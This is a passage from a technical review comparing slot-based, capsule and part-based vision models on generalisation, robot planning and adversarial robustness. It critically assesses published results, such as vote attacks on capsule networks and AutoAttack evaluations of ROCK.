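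Compression alone does not explain the gains. Kapl and colleagues found that two other ways of reducing the patches to seven vectors lowered the small network's accuracy on CLEVRTex. A learned attention layer lowered it by 1.2 to 4.8 points, and k-means, a standard clustering method, by 3.1 to 16.5 points.

The remaining difference was that the slot module was trained to reconstruct features from the training scenes before the question-answering stage, while the attention layer learned only from the questions. The researchers also tried replacing slot attention with an attention layer during the reconstruction stage. This version did worse, but they say it may have needed more tuning.

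Some of the errors would have occurred with any representation. A network given the true properties of every object instead of an image answered almost perfectly about familiar combinations, but after training on the smaller sets it also did notably worse on new ones. In the earlier notation, h failed even though g was perfect.

### Unusual photographs and "natural adversarial" questions

*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* extends the comparison to photographs. The researchers connected each image encoder to a language model, trained the combination to answer questions about images, and tested it on several benchmarks without further training. The slot encoders supplied seven vectors per image, and DINOv2 supplied 196. The researchers also replaced the image vectors with random noise to measure how well the language model could guess answers from the questions alone.

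OOD-CV contains photographs with unusual textures and backgrounds. In SugarCrepe, the model must choose between a correct caption and a similar false one, such as one with two attributes swapped. NaturalBench pairs images with questions whose right answer changes with the image, so a model that ignores the image fails. GQA contains more ordinary questions about everyday scenes.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. DINOSAURv2 groups frozen DINOv2 features into slots, so it is the closest comparison to DINOv2 alone. mFRESA, the strongest slot encoder on these four tests, learns by reconstructing pixels and edge directions as well as DINOv2 features.

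| Test | Language model | Noise instead of image | DINOv2 | DINOSAURv2 | mFRESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Phi-2 | 38.2 | 57.8 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| GQA | Qwen2 | 40.3 | 61.8 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| OOD-CV | Phi-2 | 51.0 | 58.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| OOD-CV | Qwen2 | 51.0 | 58.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| SugarCrepe | Phi-2 | 49.4 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 77.3 |
| SugarCrepe | Qwen2 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 78.2 | 83.2 |
| NaturalBench | Phi-2 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
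| NaturalBench | Qwen2 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

The researchers call the slot encoders competitive with DINOv2 on OOD-CV. The scores are close partly because a language model can reach 51% without the image. With Phi-2, DINOv2 adds 7.0 points to that figure and DINOSAURv2 adds 2.9. With Qwen2, the gains are 7.4 and 5.7 points, so the slots preserve more of the benefit. The slots do not improve on the DINOv2 features they came from with either language model.

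The slot encoders were clearly behind on SugarCrepe and NaturalBench. These tests require a model to attach attributes to the right objects and to understand relations, which slots should in theory make easier. Compressing a photograph into seven vectors probably discards details that the questions depend on. Slots did better on questions that ask how many objects there would be if someone added or removed a few. On these, the best slot encoder beat DINOv2 by 39.1% to 37.0% when the language model was Phi-2, but did not beat it with Qwen2.

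The researchers describe NaturalBench as a test of "natural adversarial" examples, which are unmodified photographs that are hard for models, with no perturbation computed against the model under test. The score therefore measures how well a model understands difficult images, not how well it resists PGD.

A real attacker could target the pretrained network directly. Many slot systems share the same public backbone, so the attacker could compute a perturbation that changes the backbone's patch vectors without knowing anything about the slots. Silva and colleagues' label-free attack on vision transformers, described earlier, worked in much the same way.

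### Planning with and without slots

A robot that plans needs a representation that supports predictions as well as answers. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, studied *world models*, networks that predict how the representation of a scene will change after an action. They compared three:

- SlotContrast-WM groups pretrained features into slots and predicts the future slots.
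- DINO-WM predicts the pretrained patch vectors directly.
- LeWM describes the whole image with one vector. It uses no pretrained features and learns its image encoder "end to end", together with the predictions.

All three used the same planner. It draws 300 random sequences of actions and asks the world model to predict where each one leads. It keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted outcomes are closest to a picture of the goal, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process 30 times. With K slots, the distance to the goal is

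J = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − zₖ‖²

where ẑₖ is the prediction for slot k and zₖ is the same slot in the goal picture.

In PushT, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position on a flat surface. Random actions succeed 2% of the time. In OGBench-Cube, a simulated robot arm has to bring a cube within 4 cm of its goal. This test is much easier, because random actions succeed 48% of the time.

SlotContrast-WM solved 84.7% of PushT problems under familiar conditions. The researchers then changed one feature of the scene at a time, without retraining the model. In PushT, they changed the colours of the disc, block, goal and background, added a distracting object, and altered sizes and shapes. In OGBench-Cube, they changed the colours of the cube, arm and floor, altered the cube's size and the lighting, and shifted the camera angle by five degrees.

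When objects in PushT changed appearance, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour lowered the success rates of all three, LeWM's most of all. In OGBench-Cube, SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. LeWM handled new object colours and sizes fairly well, but changes to the background colour or camera angle lowered its success rate to near the 48% that random actions achieve.

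Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that pretrained features appear to be the main source of robustness to changes in appearance. The similar results of SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM support this. LeWM's failure is weaker evidence because LeWM differs from DINO-WM both in lacking pretrained features and in compressing the image into a single vector, which a new background could alter throughout. Testing a version of LeWM with a pretrained single vector would show which difference matters more.

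All three models failed in PushT when the disc or the block had a new shape. A square block turns differently from a T when pushed at its edge, so predictions learned from the T no longer apply. Even a perfect description of the square would not fix this without a better model of how objects move.

#### Do better slots make better plans?

To test whether cleaner grouping improves planning, Nazirjonov and colleagues took copies of the slot encoder from different points in its training and built a world model on each. In PushT, planning success correlated strongly with the adjusted Rand index (r = 0.96), the grouping score introduced earlier, and with a second score based on the overlap between predicted and true masks (r = 0.94). The gains in planning success levelled off once the grouping was good. In OGBench-Cube they levelled off early, probably because the large, easily segmented arm dominates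 the scores and the small cube hardly affects them.

The correlation does not prove that the grouping caused the improvement. As training continued, the slots may also have become better at recording position or shape, which would help the planner even if the masks stayed the same.

Another slot encoder, VideoSAUR, split objects between slots and mixed them with the background, but still reached 74.7% in PushT. It reached 85.3% when the researchers also supplied the agent's position and trained the world model to predict a hidden slot from the others. The planner could therefore succeed without clean slots, although having them made both additions unnecessary.

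*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* found the opposite. Across four slot encoders, better masks were associated with slightly lower accuracy on questions about photographs (rank correlation −0.2). FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks and the lowest accuracy, but it also fine-tunes the DINOv2 network on a comparatively small set of images, which may have damaged the features. Four models are too few to establish a trend, although Dittadi and colleagues also found that good grouping did not guarantee useful slots.

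#### What the planning comparison leaves uncontrolled

SlotContrast-WM used features from DINOv3, while DINO-WM used features from the older DINOv2. The paper describes the two sets of features as the same in one place and as similar in another. DINOv3's patch features are stronger, which could account for some or all of SlotContrast-WM's advantage in PushT.

The slot encoder was also trained separately for each environment, so its slots could adapt to the disc and the block even though its DINOv3 features were frozen. DINO-WM used general-purpose patch vectors unchanged.

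The two systems also weight objects differently when they measure the distance to the goal. DINO-WM averages the error over all patches, so if the disc covered 4 of 196 patches, it would supply about 2% of the terms in that average. SlotContrast-WM has four slots in PushT, so a disc with its own slot supplies a quarter of the terms. This is a benefit of slots, since it may make the planner more sensitive to small objects, but a designer could get a similar effect by giving more weight to the patches that cover the disc.

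Running DINO-WM on DINOv3 features, or SlotContrast-WM on DINOv2 features, would remove the most obvious confound. Until someone does so, the small lead in PushT is weak evidence that slots add robustness.

### Robots under new lighting, textures and clutter

The strongest results for slots come from robots that learn by imitation. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen image encoders in the MetaWorld simulator and on a real robot arm, which stacked bowls, put a screwdriver in a drawer, dropped cans in a bin and placed plates in a rack. In the matched comparison, one policy received 196 patch vectors from DINOv2 and another received ten slots computed from the same features.

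The table shows success rates after the scene changed. The slot module in the second row was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the one in the third row was trained on videos of robots. Theia, which has no slots, combines knowledge from several large vision networks.

| Encoder | Simulator: added objects | Simulator: textures | Simulator: lighting | Real robot: added objects | Real robot: textures |
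|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| DINOv2 with slots, COCO | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| DINOv2 with slots, robot videos | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |
| Theia | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |

With the same backbone, slots trained on COCO raised success in the simulator by 21 points under new textures and by 19 points under new lighting. They also helped on the real robot, but each success rate there comes from only 48 trials, so 6% versus 27% is about 3 successes versus 13. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025), an earlier version of the study, had only ten real-robot trials per task. These gains are much larger than any in the question-answering or planning studies.

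Training on robot videos instead of COCO raised the slot policy's success with added objects in the simulator from 21% to 46%, but lowered it from 48% to 36% under new textures. Theia, an encoder without slots, did about as well overall in the simulator. Its average success over the three tests was 47%, compared with 46% for slots trained on COCO and 49% for slots trained on robot videos.

The slot systems also had an extra component that carried information from one video frame to the next, and they gave the policy about a twentieth as many vectors. With only 50 demonstrations per task on the real robot, a policy may learn more easily from ten vectors than from 196. The study has no control that compresses the patches without grouping them, although Kapl and colleagues used one for question answering.

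#### When there are too few slots

Slots trained on COCO did worse than plain DINOv2 when the simulator added distracting objects. Chapin and colleagues traced this to *slot merging*. Every patch must be assigned to a slot, so when new objects outnumber the available slots, their features get mixed into the slots for the gripper or the target.

The number of slots can change after the encoder is trained, because all slots start from the same random distribution. The researchers varied this number for the encoder trained on robot videos and trained a new policy each time. Success in scenes with added objects rose from 34% with four slots to 60% with twenty, but success in familiar scenes fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with twenty. The extra slots probably split familiar objects into pieces, and they gave the policy more vectors to process. A designer therefore has to choose the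 number of slots by guessing how cluttered the scenes will be.

#### New positions and hidden objects

In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) changed only the positions of objects and kept the scene's appearance constant. A simulated arm had to pick up a red cube and move it to a target, starting from positions absent from training. It succeeded in 55.0% of trials with frozen DINO features grouped into slots, 32.6% with a single DINO vector per camera, and 31.7% with a four-by-four grid of patches.

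The comparison may be unfair to the grid, which used 16 patch vectors from each camera, whereas the slots drew on all 196. A policy that received every patch succeeded in only 1% of trials, but memory limits forced it to work from a single frame and plan one step at a time, so Li and colleagues do not treat this result as evidence against dense features. Giving the slot policy the target's location in the camera images raised its success rate from 31.0% to 55.0%, a gain about as large as the one the slots seemed to provide.

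The same system stacked one cube on another in only 5.3% of trials. The arm often hid the cube from one of the cameras as it approached, and the slots kept no memory of objects that had disappeared from view. In 72% of trials, the robot never grasped the cube.

### Cutting out the background

If slots help mainly by keeping an object separate from its background, masking out the background pixels could do the same thing more directly. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that segmentation models, which learn to outline objects from human-made masks, already separate objects better than slots do. On MOVi-E, a set of scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the segmentation model HQES scored 63.8 for mask overlap, against 29.9 for the best slot model.

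The OCCAM method outlines every object in a photograph with a mask, makes a separate picture of each one on a grey background, and enlarges it. CLIP then classifies the picture that most probably shows the main object. Pixels outside the chosen mask cannot influence this final classification. CLIP is the same with and without the masks, so the comparison is matched.

The difficulty is choosing the picture. One version of OCCAM chooses the picture for which CLIP assigns the highest probability to the correct label, which requires knowing that label. The other chooses the picture for which the predictions of a group of five CLIP models are least uncertain. The table gives results for HQES masks on four sets of images with misleading backgrounds. One of these, Waterbirds, places birds on land or water regardless of where they live. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the table gives accuracy on the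 group of images that the model classifies least accurately.

| Test | CLIP on the whole image | Mask chosen without the label | Mask chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The paper's main results use the correct label to choose among the masks. Rubinstein and colleagues say this version measures mask quality and is not meant for practical use. It can also exaggerate the masks' value, because it gives the classifier several attempts. With two classes and five pictures, each with an independent 50% chance of being classified correctly, at least one would be right 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The researchers reply that, with HQES masks, choosing by label gives results very close to those from classifying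 the true main object.

Without the label, masks still produced a very large gain on ImageNet-D and a smaller one on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, but they reduced accuracy on ImageNet-9. Masks from FT-DINOSAUR, the slot model, gave smaller gains on Waterbirds and ImageNet-D and a larger loss on ImageNet-9, where accuracy fell to 84.0%.

Masks can also help measure how much of a failure is due to the background. On CounterAnimals, CLIP is 15.0 points less accurate for animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on dirt, than for animals in typical ones. Replacing the background with grey reduced the gap only to 8.5 points, even when OCCAM used the correct label to choose the mask. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the animals in the unusual photographs are themselves harder to recognise.

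If an attacker perturbed the image, replacing the background with grey would remove every perturbed pixel outside the mask before CLIP classified the object. Perturbed pixels inside the mask would remain. The segmentation model would also still receive the whole perturbed image, so the mask could be wrong, as it was in the attack on promptable segmentation models.

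## Recognising objects from their parts

OCCAM keeps or discards each object whole. A recogniser could instead divide the object into parts, then identify it from the parts and their arrangement. The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed in his 1987 theory of *recognition-by-components* that people recognise objects this way. In his theory, the parts come from a set of at most 36 simple solids, such as bricks, cylinders and cones. For example, a curved tube on the side of a cylinder makes a mug, but the same tube across the top makes a bucket.

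Biederman argued that people can find these parts even in a degraded image, because they rely on simple properties of edges, such as whether they are straight or curved. Two or three parts are usually enough to recognise the object. In *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended this argument to adversarial attacks, suggesting that networks may be easy to fool partly because they learn only from category labels and have no built-in tendency to recognise objects by their parts.

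### What an attacker would have to falsify

Under the earlier formula r = min(r₁, …, rₙ), one misread symbol was enough to change the answer. Parts can be redundant, so a system can misread one and still recognise the object. Suppose a system identifies a bird by majority vote over five parts, and noise makes it misread each part independently with probability 10%. The majority is then wrong less than 1% of the time.

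Redundancy helps less against an attacker. Suppose the system reads each part only from that part's own pixels, and that falsifying the five parts takes changes of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 6 brightness levels. The ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing the tail leaves the full budget available for the head. The attacker can therefore falsify the three weakest parts together with a budget of 4 levels, rather than the sum of 9. The majority rule raises the budget an attacker needs from 2 levels to 4.

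The attacker must also make the false parts fit together, because a dog's head on a car door matches no known object. Pushing several parts towards the same wrong object is harder than pushing each part towards its nearest wrong label. But two or three false parts may be enough to fool a network that needs only that many to recognise an object.

### How capsules vote

Capsule networks build the arrangement of parts into the network. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) describes a *capsule* as a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector for one part or object, such as a nose or a face. In the best-known version, the vector's length represents the network's confidence that the part or object is present, and its direction encodes properties including *pose* (position, orientation and size).

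The network uses each part to predict the pose of the whole. Suppose it finds a mouth at (10, 4) in a picture and predicts that the centre of the face is three units above it, at (10, 7). From an eye at (8, 9), it predicts a centre two units to the right and two down, which is also (10, 7). Because the predictions agree, the network detects a face. If someone moves the mouth to the forehead, at (10, 12), the centre predicted from the mouth moves to (10, 15), and the predictions no longer agree. Ordinary networks often still classify such a scrambled picture as a face, which De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call the "Picasso problem".

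In the network, a learned matrix W turns the vector of part i into a vote for whole j:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ

The network adds the votes for each whole, using a weight cᵢⱼ for each vote:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ

It then rescales sⱼ to a length between 0 and 1, which gives the whole's vector vⱼ. The average of three votes of length 1 also has length 1 if they point the same way, but it is zero if they point 120 degrees apart.

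A procedure called *routing* sets the weights over several rounds. It raises the weight of a vote that points in the same direction as vⱼ, as measured by their dot product. The weights of each part add up to 1 across the wholes, so the wholes compete for parts much as slots compete for locations. Routing can therefore amplify an error once enough votes favour the wrong whole.

The usual training doesn't require a capsule to represent a nose or a mouth. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the learned poses don't have to correspond to geometric poses either.

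### Were capsule networks harder to fool?

Geoffrey Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst reported in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018) that capsule networks withstood white-box attacks better than comparable convolutional networks. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues tested this in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), using four attacks on four sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. The two kinds of network were almost equally accurate on the unperturbed images in each set.

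The four attacks had no fixed limit on the size of the change to an image. Three looked for a small change that fooled the network on a given image, and the fourth looked for one "universal" change that reduced accuracy across many images to below 50%. The table gives the average ℓ₂ norm of the changes, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network. A larger number means that the network was harder to fool.

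| Images | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Michels and colleagues conclude that sufficiently sophisticated attacks fool capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones, but the figures are more mixed. Fooling the capsule network took a larger change to the input in nine of the sixteen comparisons, although on CIFAR-10 it was easier to fool with three of the four attacks.

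The results depended heavily on the attack. DeepFool, which follows gradients, needed changes nearly twice as large for the capsule network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The boundary attack, which uses only the network's decisions, needed smaller changes for the capsule network on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Gradient masking could produce this pattern, but the Carlini-Wagner attack also follows gradients and did not have the same difficulty.

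### An attack on the votes

*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) found stronger evidence that the routing stage was misleading the attacks. It compared ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with a capsule network that used a ResNet-18 to extract its part capsules. With ordinary training, the ResNet classified about 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and the capsule network about 93%. Under PGD with a budget of about 8/255, their accuracy fell to 0% and 17.3%, respectively.

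PGD had full access to the capsule network's weights, but its gradients had to pass back through several rounds of routing. Gu and colleagues suspected that routing obscured the gradients, so they designed an attack that bypassed it and targeted the votes. With the same perturbation budget, this attack reduced the network's accuracy to 4.83%, compared with 17.3% under PGD. On SVHN, it reduced accuracy to 8.1%, compared with 34.8% under PGD.

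Under plain PGD, the capsule network appeared robust on about one CIFAR-10 image in six, but an attack adapted to the network's structure reduced this to 4.83%. A white-box attack is therefore not necessarily adaptive. Gu and colleagues do not claim the remaining robustness as an advantage of capsules, because their capsule network has more parameters than the ResNet and a better attack might lower the figure further.

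Under PGD, most votes for the correct class became nearly perpendicular to that class's vector, so they contributed almost nothing to it. The votes for the leading wrong class became longer, and routing gave them more weight. The network had 1,024 part capsules, so the attack had changed many votes in a consistent way. Every capsule depended on the same image and ResNet-18, so one perturbation could affect them all.

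Adversarial training removed most of the difference between the two kinds of network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show accuracy under PGD attacks aimed at the network's outputs and at the votes, respectively.

| Network | Training | Clean | Attack on outputs | Attack on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% | – |
| Capsules | Ordinary | 92.8% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
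| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.5% | 43.9% | – |
| Capsules | Adversarial | 75.0% | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Capsules | Adversarial, including attacks on votes | 76.4% | 49.6% | 44.1% |

The best capsule network was 0.2 points more robust than the ResNet under the stronger attack, but about three points less accurate on clean images. On SVHN, it was about one point less robust.

### Detecting attacks by reconstruction

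A capsule network may also help detect an attack. During training, it learns to redraw the input from the capsule for the correct class. Yao Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) proposed redrawing each new image from the capsule for the predicted class and flagging the image if the two versions differ too much. If an attack makes the network classify a shirt as a shoe, the redrawn image should look more like a shoe and so not match the picture of the shirt. They set the threshold for this difference so that it flagged 5% of ordinary images.

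Gu and colleagues tested this defence on Fashion-MNIST. When they attacked the votes with PGD and ignored the detector, 94.7% of attempts fooled the classifier, and 55.3% both fooled it and escaped detection. When the attack also tried to keep the reconstruction error low, 86.1% did both. Against a convolutional network with the same kind of reconstruction, an attack that accounted for the detector succeeded in 81.2% of attempts, so capsules gave no extra protection.

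These figures may overstate the failure somewhat. Qin and colleagues had found that some undetected images had visibly turned into the class the attacker wanted, so a person might agree with the network.

Another way to detect attacks is to compare the predicted label with the parts in the image. UnMask, a system built by Scott Freitas and colleagues (2020), flags an image if its parts do not fit the predicted label. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) point out in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* that Freitas and colleagues did not evaluate UnMask against an attacker who knew about the check.

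### Classifying from a map of parts

Sitawarin and colleagues use parts for the classification itself. In the notation y = h(g(x)), their recogniser g is a segmentation network that gives every pixel a score for each type of part and for the background. A tiny classifier, h, receives only this map of scores. Unlike capsules, the parts have names and come from human annotations.

They tested two ways of summarising the map. One averages it down to a four-by-four grid, which preserves roughly where each part is. The other describes each part with five numbers: a confidence score, the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, and its spread in each direction. Either way, the whole system has 26.7 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for the baseline ResNet-50.

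Both stages learn together from a combined loss:

L = (1 − c)·L_class + c·L_parts

L_class penalises a wrong class, L_parts penalises wrong part labels, and c sets the balance between them. Every step is differentiable, so an attack can follow gradients from the class scores back to the pixels.

The tests covered 11 broad categories from Part-ImageNet, two classes from Cityscapes (people and vehicles), and five classes from PASCAL-Part. All the networks in the table had adversarial training. TRADES is a version of this training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, set here to favour clean accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The part model shown uses five numbers per part.

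| Training | Network | Part-ImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7% / 37.7% | 79.5% / 68.4% | 47.1% / 37.8% |
| PGD | Part model | 86.5% / 39.2% | 94.2% / 69.9% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6% / 7.7% | 96.7% / 52.5% | 80.2% / 12.6% |
| TRADES | Part model | 90.8% / 24.1% | 97.1% / 63.0% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

With PGD training, the part model was much more accurate on clean images but only slightly more robust. With TRADES, the two networks had similar clean accuracy on both datasets, and the part model was 16.4 points more robust on Part-ImageNet and 10.5 points more robust on Cityscapes. Using parts improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but did not replace adversarial training.

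Sitawarin and colleagues also designed attacks on the segmentation network, either together with the classifier or before it, but none was stronger than AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack could use gradients through both stages, this evaluation is more convincing than the early tests of capsules.

The successful attacks typically changed the labels of the parts but left their outlines intact. For example, a bird's wing could keep its shape but be labelled as a part of another animal. The segmentation network correctly labelled more than 80% of pixels in clean images and about 70% under attack. The attacker only needs to change the labels, which are apparently easier to change than the outlines.

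For the corruption tests, the researchers trained ten networks of each type without adversarial training. The part model scored 85.8% on corrupted images and the ResNet-50 82.3%. When objects appeared on backgrounds from another class, the part model scored 65.1% and the ResNet-50 58.6%. About one point of these gains may reflect the part models' higher clean accuracy.

### ROCK and its rules for connecting parts

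ROCK, which Li, Wang and colleagues based on Biederman's theory, represents the arrangement of parts explicitly. A segmentation network first produces a coarse map of parts. For each type of part, a hand-designed stage keeps the largest connected region and discards the rest as probable errors. It then checks the remaining regions against rules such as "a bird's head connects to its torso". A rule matches if the regions for its two parts touch.

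The score for class c is

S_c = Σ Nᵣ·Pᵣ (over the rules that match) / Σ Nᵣ (over all the rules for the class)

Nᵣ is the number of times rule r held in the training images, so common connections count for more. Pᵣ is the network's confidence in the two parts, added up over their pixels. ROCK chooses the class with the highest score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bird has three rules: head to torso (N = 100), torso to leg (N = 60) and torso to wing (N = 40). In one photograph the legs are hidden, and the other two connections have confidences of 30 and 25. The bird's score is (100 × 30 + 40 × 25) / 200 = 20. If an attack turns the head into a dog's head, the bird still scores 5 from its torso and wing. The dog's head adds nothing to the dog's score unless it touches a dog's torso, so ROCK still classifies the photograph as a bird. The attacker has to change the torso as well, which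 is consistent with the original argument.

Li and colleagues trained ROCK with and without adversarial training and tested both versions with AutoAttack. Pascal-Part-C has 10 classes and PartImageNet-C has 125. The last column shows the most robust of three conventional networks in each condition. The rows with adversarial training use an enhanced version of TRADES.

| Images | Training | Budget | ROCK | Best conventional network |
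|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part-C | Ordinary | 1/255 | 23.3% | 3.9% |
| Pascal-Part-C | Ordinary | 2/255 | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Pascal-Part-C | Adversarial | 8/255 | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| PartImageNet-C | Ordinary | 0.5/255 | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| PartImageNet-C | Ordinary | 1/255 | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| PartImageNet-C | Adversarial | 8/255 | 17.3% | 14.2% |

Without adversarial training, ROCK had an advantage only against extremely small perturbations. A budget of 0.5/255 is half a brightness level, which an ordinary image file cannot store. With adversarial training, ROCK led the best conventional network, which was larger, by about three points and a standard ResNet-50 by between five and six.

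ROCK also handled common corruptions slightly better. With ordinary training, it averaged 40.4% accuracy on corrupted PartImageNet-C images, while the best conventional network averaged 38.8%. ROCK was the worst of the four networks under zoom blur and the best under fog.

#### How adaptive were the attacks on ROCK?

A rule either matches or does not, so no gradient passes through that decision. Li and colleagues therefore made a serious attempt at an adaptive evaluation, designing five attacks to work around the missing gradient. Four tried to corrupt the map of parts in different ways, and the fifth ignored the matching step and attacked the rest of the score. They reported the lowest accuracy under any of the five, and AutoAttack used the gradients from the most successful one.

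ROCK was also tested with attacks that use only its outputs, and the results show that a weak attack can greatly overstate robustness. Under one such attack, SPSA, ROCK kept 52.3% accuracy on Pascal-Part-C at 8/255, while a ResNet-50 kept 10.7%. But AutoAttack reduced ROCK to 5.7% at only 2/255, and every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. ROCK's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 5.7%, which means SPSA overstated it by at least 46 points.

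Attacking the map of parts effectively may also be harder than it looks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) combined new and existing attacks on well-known segmentation models that were supposed to be robust, and found most of them far more vulnerable than earlier tests had indicated. The study did not include ROCK, but four of the five adaptive attacks used to test it depend on corrupting a segmentation.

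In 2026, two of ROCK's developers warned in a follow-up paper that they may have overestimated ROCK's robustness because of the matching step. A brief search found no independent attempt to attack ROCK again, though one may exist.

### Structure or extra labels?

Part models receive more information in training than a conventional classifier because the parts in each image are labelled. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect of these labels by training their part models on Part-ImageNet without them, so that only the architecture differed from that of a conventional classifier.

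| Network, with PGD training | Part labels | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part model, 4 × 4 grid | No | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part model, 4 × 4 grid | Yes | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Part model, five numbers per part | No | 78.1% | 39.9% |
| Part model, five numbers per part | Yes | 86.5% | 39.2% |

The labels account for most of the gain in clean accuracy, but not for the two-point gain in robust accuracy, which appeared without them. Labels may still help against attacks, because the researchers chose the balance c to keep the part models' robust accuracy close to the baseline's, and TRADES shows that a network can give up clean accuracy for robustness. Without part labels, the "parts" are whatever training leads the network to put in each channel.

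Rough labels worked nearly as well on Part-ImageNet. Marking only the centre of each part gave 82.6% clean and 39.7% robust accuracy. Outlining whole objects helped less than labelling parts, but it still improved on the ResNet-50.

The ROCK study separated the steps differently, starting from the same type of network with one label per image, then adding labels for every pixel, for parts, and finally the rules. The table gives accuracy under 40 steps of PGD without adversarial training, using the strongest of the five adaptive attacks for the full system.

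| Version | Pascal-Part-C, 1/255 | Pascal-Part-C, 2/255 | PartImageNet-C, 0.5/255 | PartImageNet-C, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per image | 5.4% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 5.4% |
| An object label for every pixel | 14.4% | 2.8% | 24.9% | 6.0% |
| A part label for every pixel | 19.4% | 1.7% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| With rules for connecting parts | 27.5% | 8.1% | 30.9% | 10.7% |
| With weighted rules (ROCK) | 28.2% | 8.6% | 31.3% | 10.7% |

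On Pascal-Part-C at 1/255, labelling every pixel with its object added 9.0 points, part labels added another 5.0, and the rules added 8.1. The rules are the clearest test of whether arrangement helps, since they require no further image annotation. But the matching step is the one step that gradients cannot pass through, so part of its measured benefit may be gradient masking. AutoAttack reduced the full system's accuracy from 28.2% to 23.3%, and the researchers did not report it for the version without rules. The rules also lowered clean accuracy by more than three points on both datasets.

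Another experiment suggests that people do not need to label the parts. Li and colleagues used an unsupervised method to divide objects into regions, kept the 45 categories where the regions looked reasonable, and used the connections that held in 90% of a category's training images as rules. At a perturbation size of 1/255, this version kept 19.6% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with real part labels and 8.0% for the best conventional network. On clean images, however, the unsupervised version reached only 61.0%, while the conventional networks reached 65.0% to 68.1%.

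Finer labels may also improve robustness without any part structure. *Feature Averaging* (2024) argues that ordinary training leads neurons to blend several features, which makes a network easier to fool, and that more detailed labels can counteract this. Suppose a class contains four types of object, each with its own feature, and the features are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A detector of length 1 that points in their average direction responds to each feature with strength 1/√4, or one half. A perturbation can then cancel the response with half the size it would need against a detector aligned with a single feature. Separate labels for the four types would encourage a separate detector for each.

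### Part labels on the full ImageNet

*PartImageNet++ Dataset*, the 2026 follow-up by Li, Liu and colleagues, tests part labels on a much larger scale. Annotators spent about 8,000 hours marking parts in 100 images from each of 910 ImageNet categories, and the researchers reused existing annotations for the other 90. A segmentation network trained on these images then labelled the parts in the rest of the training set.

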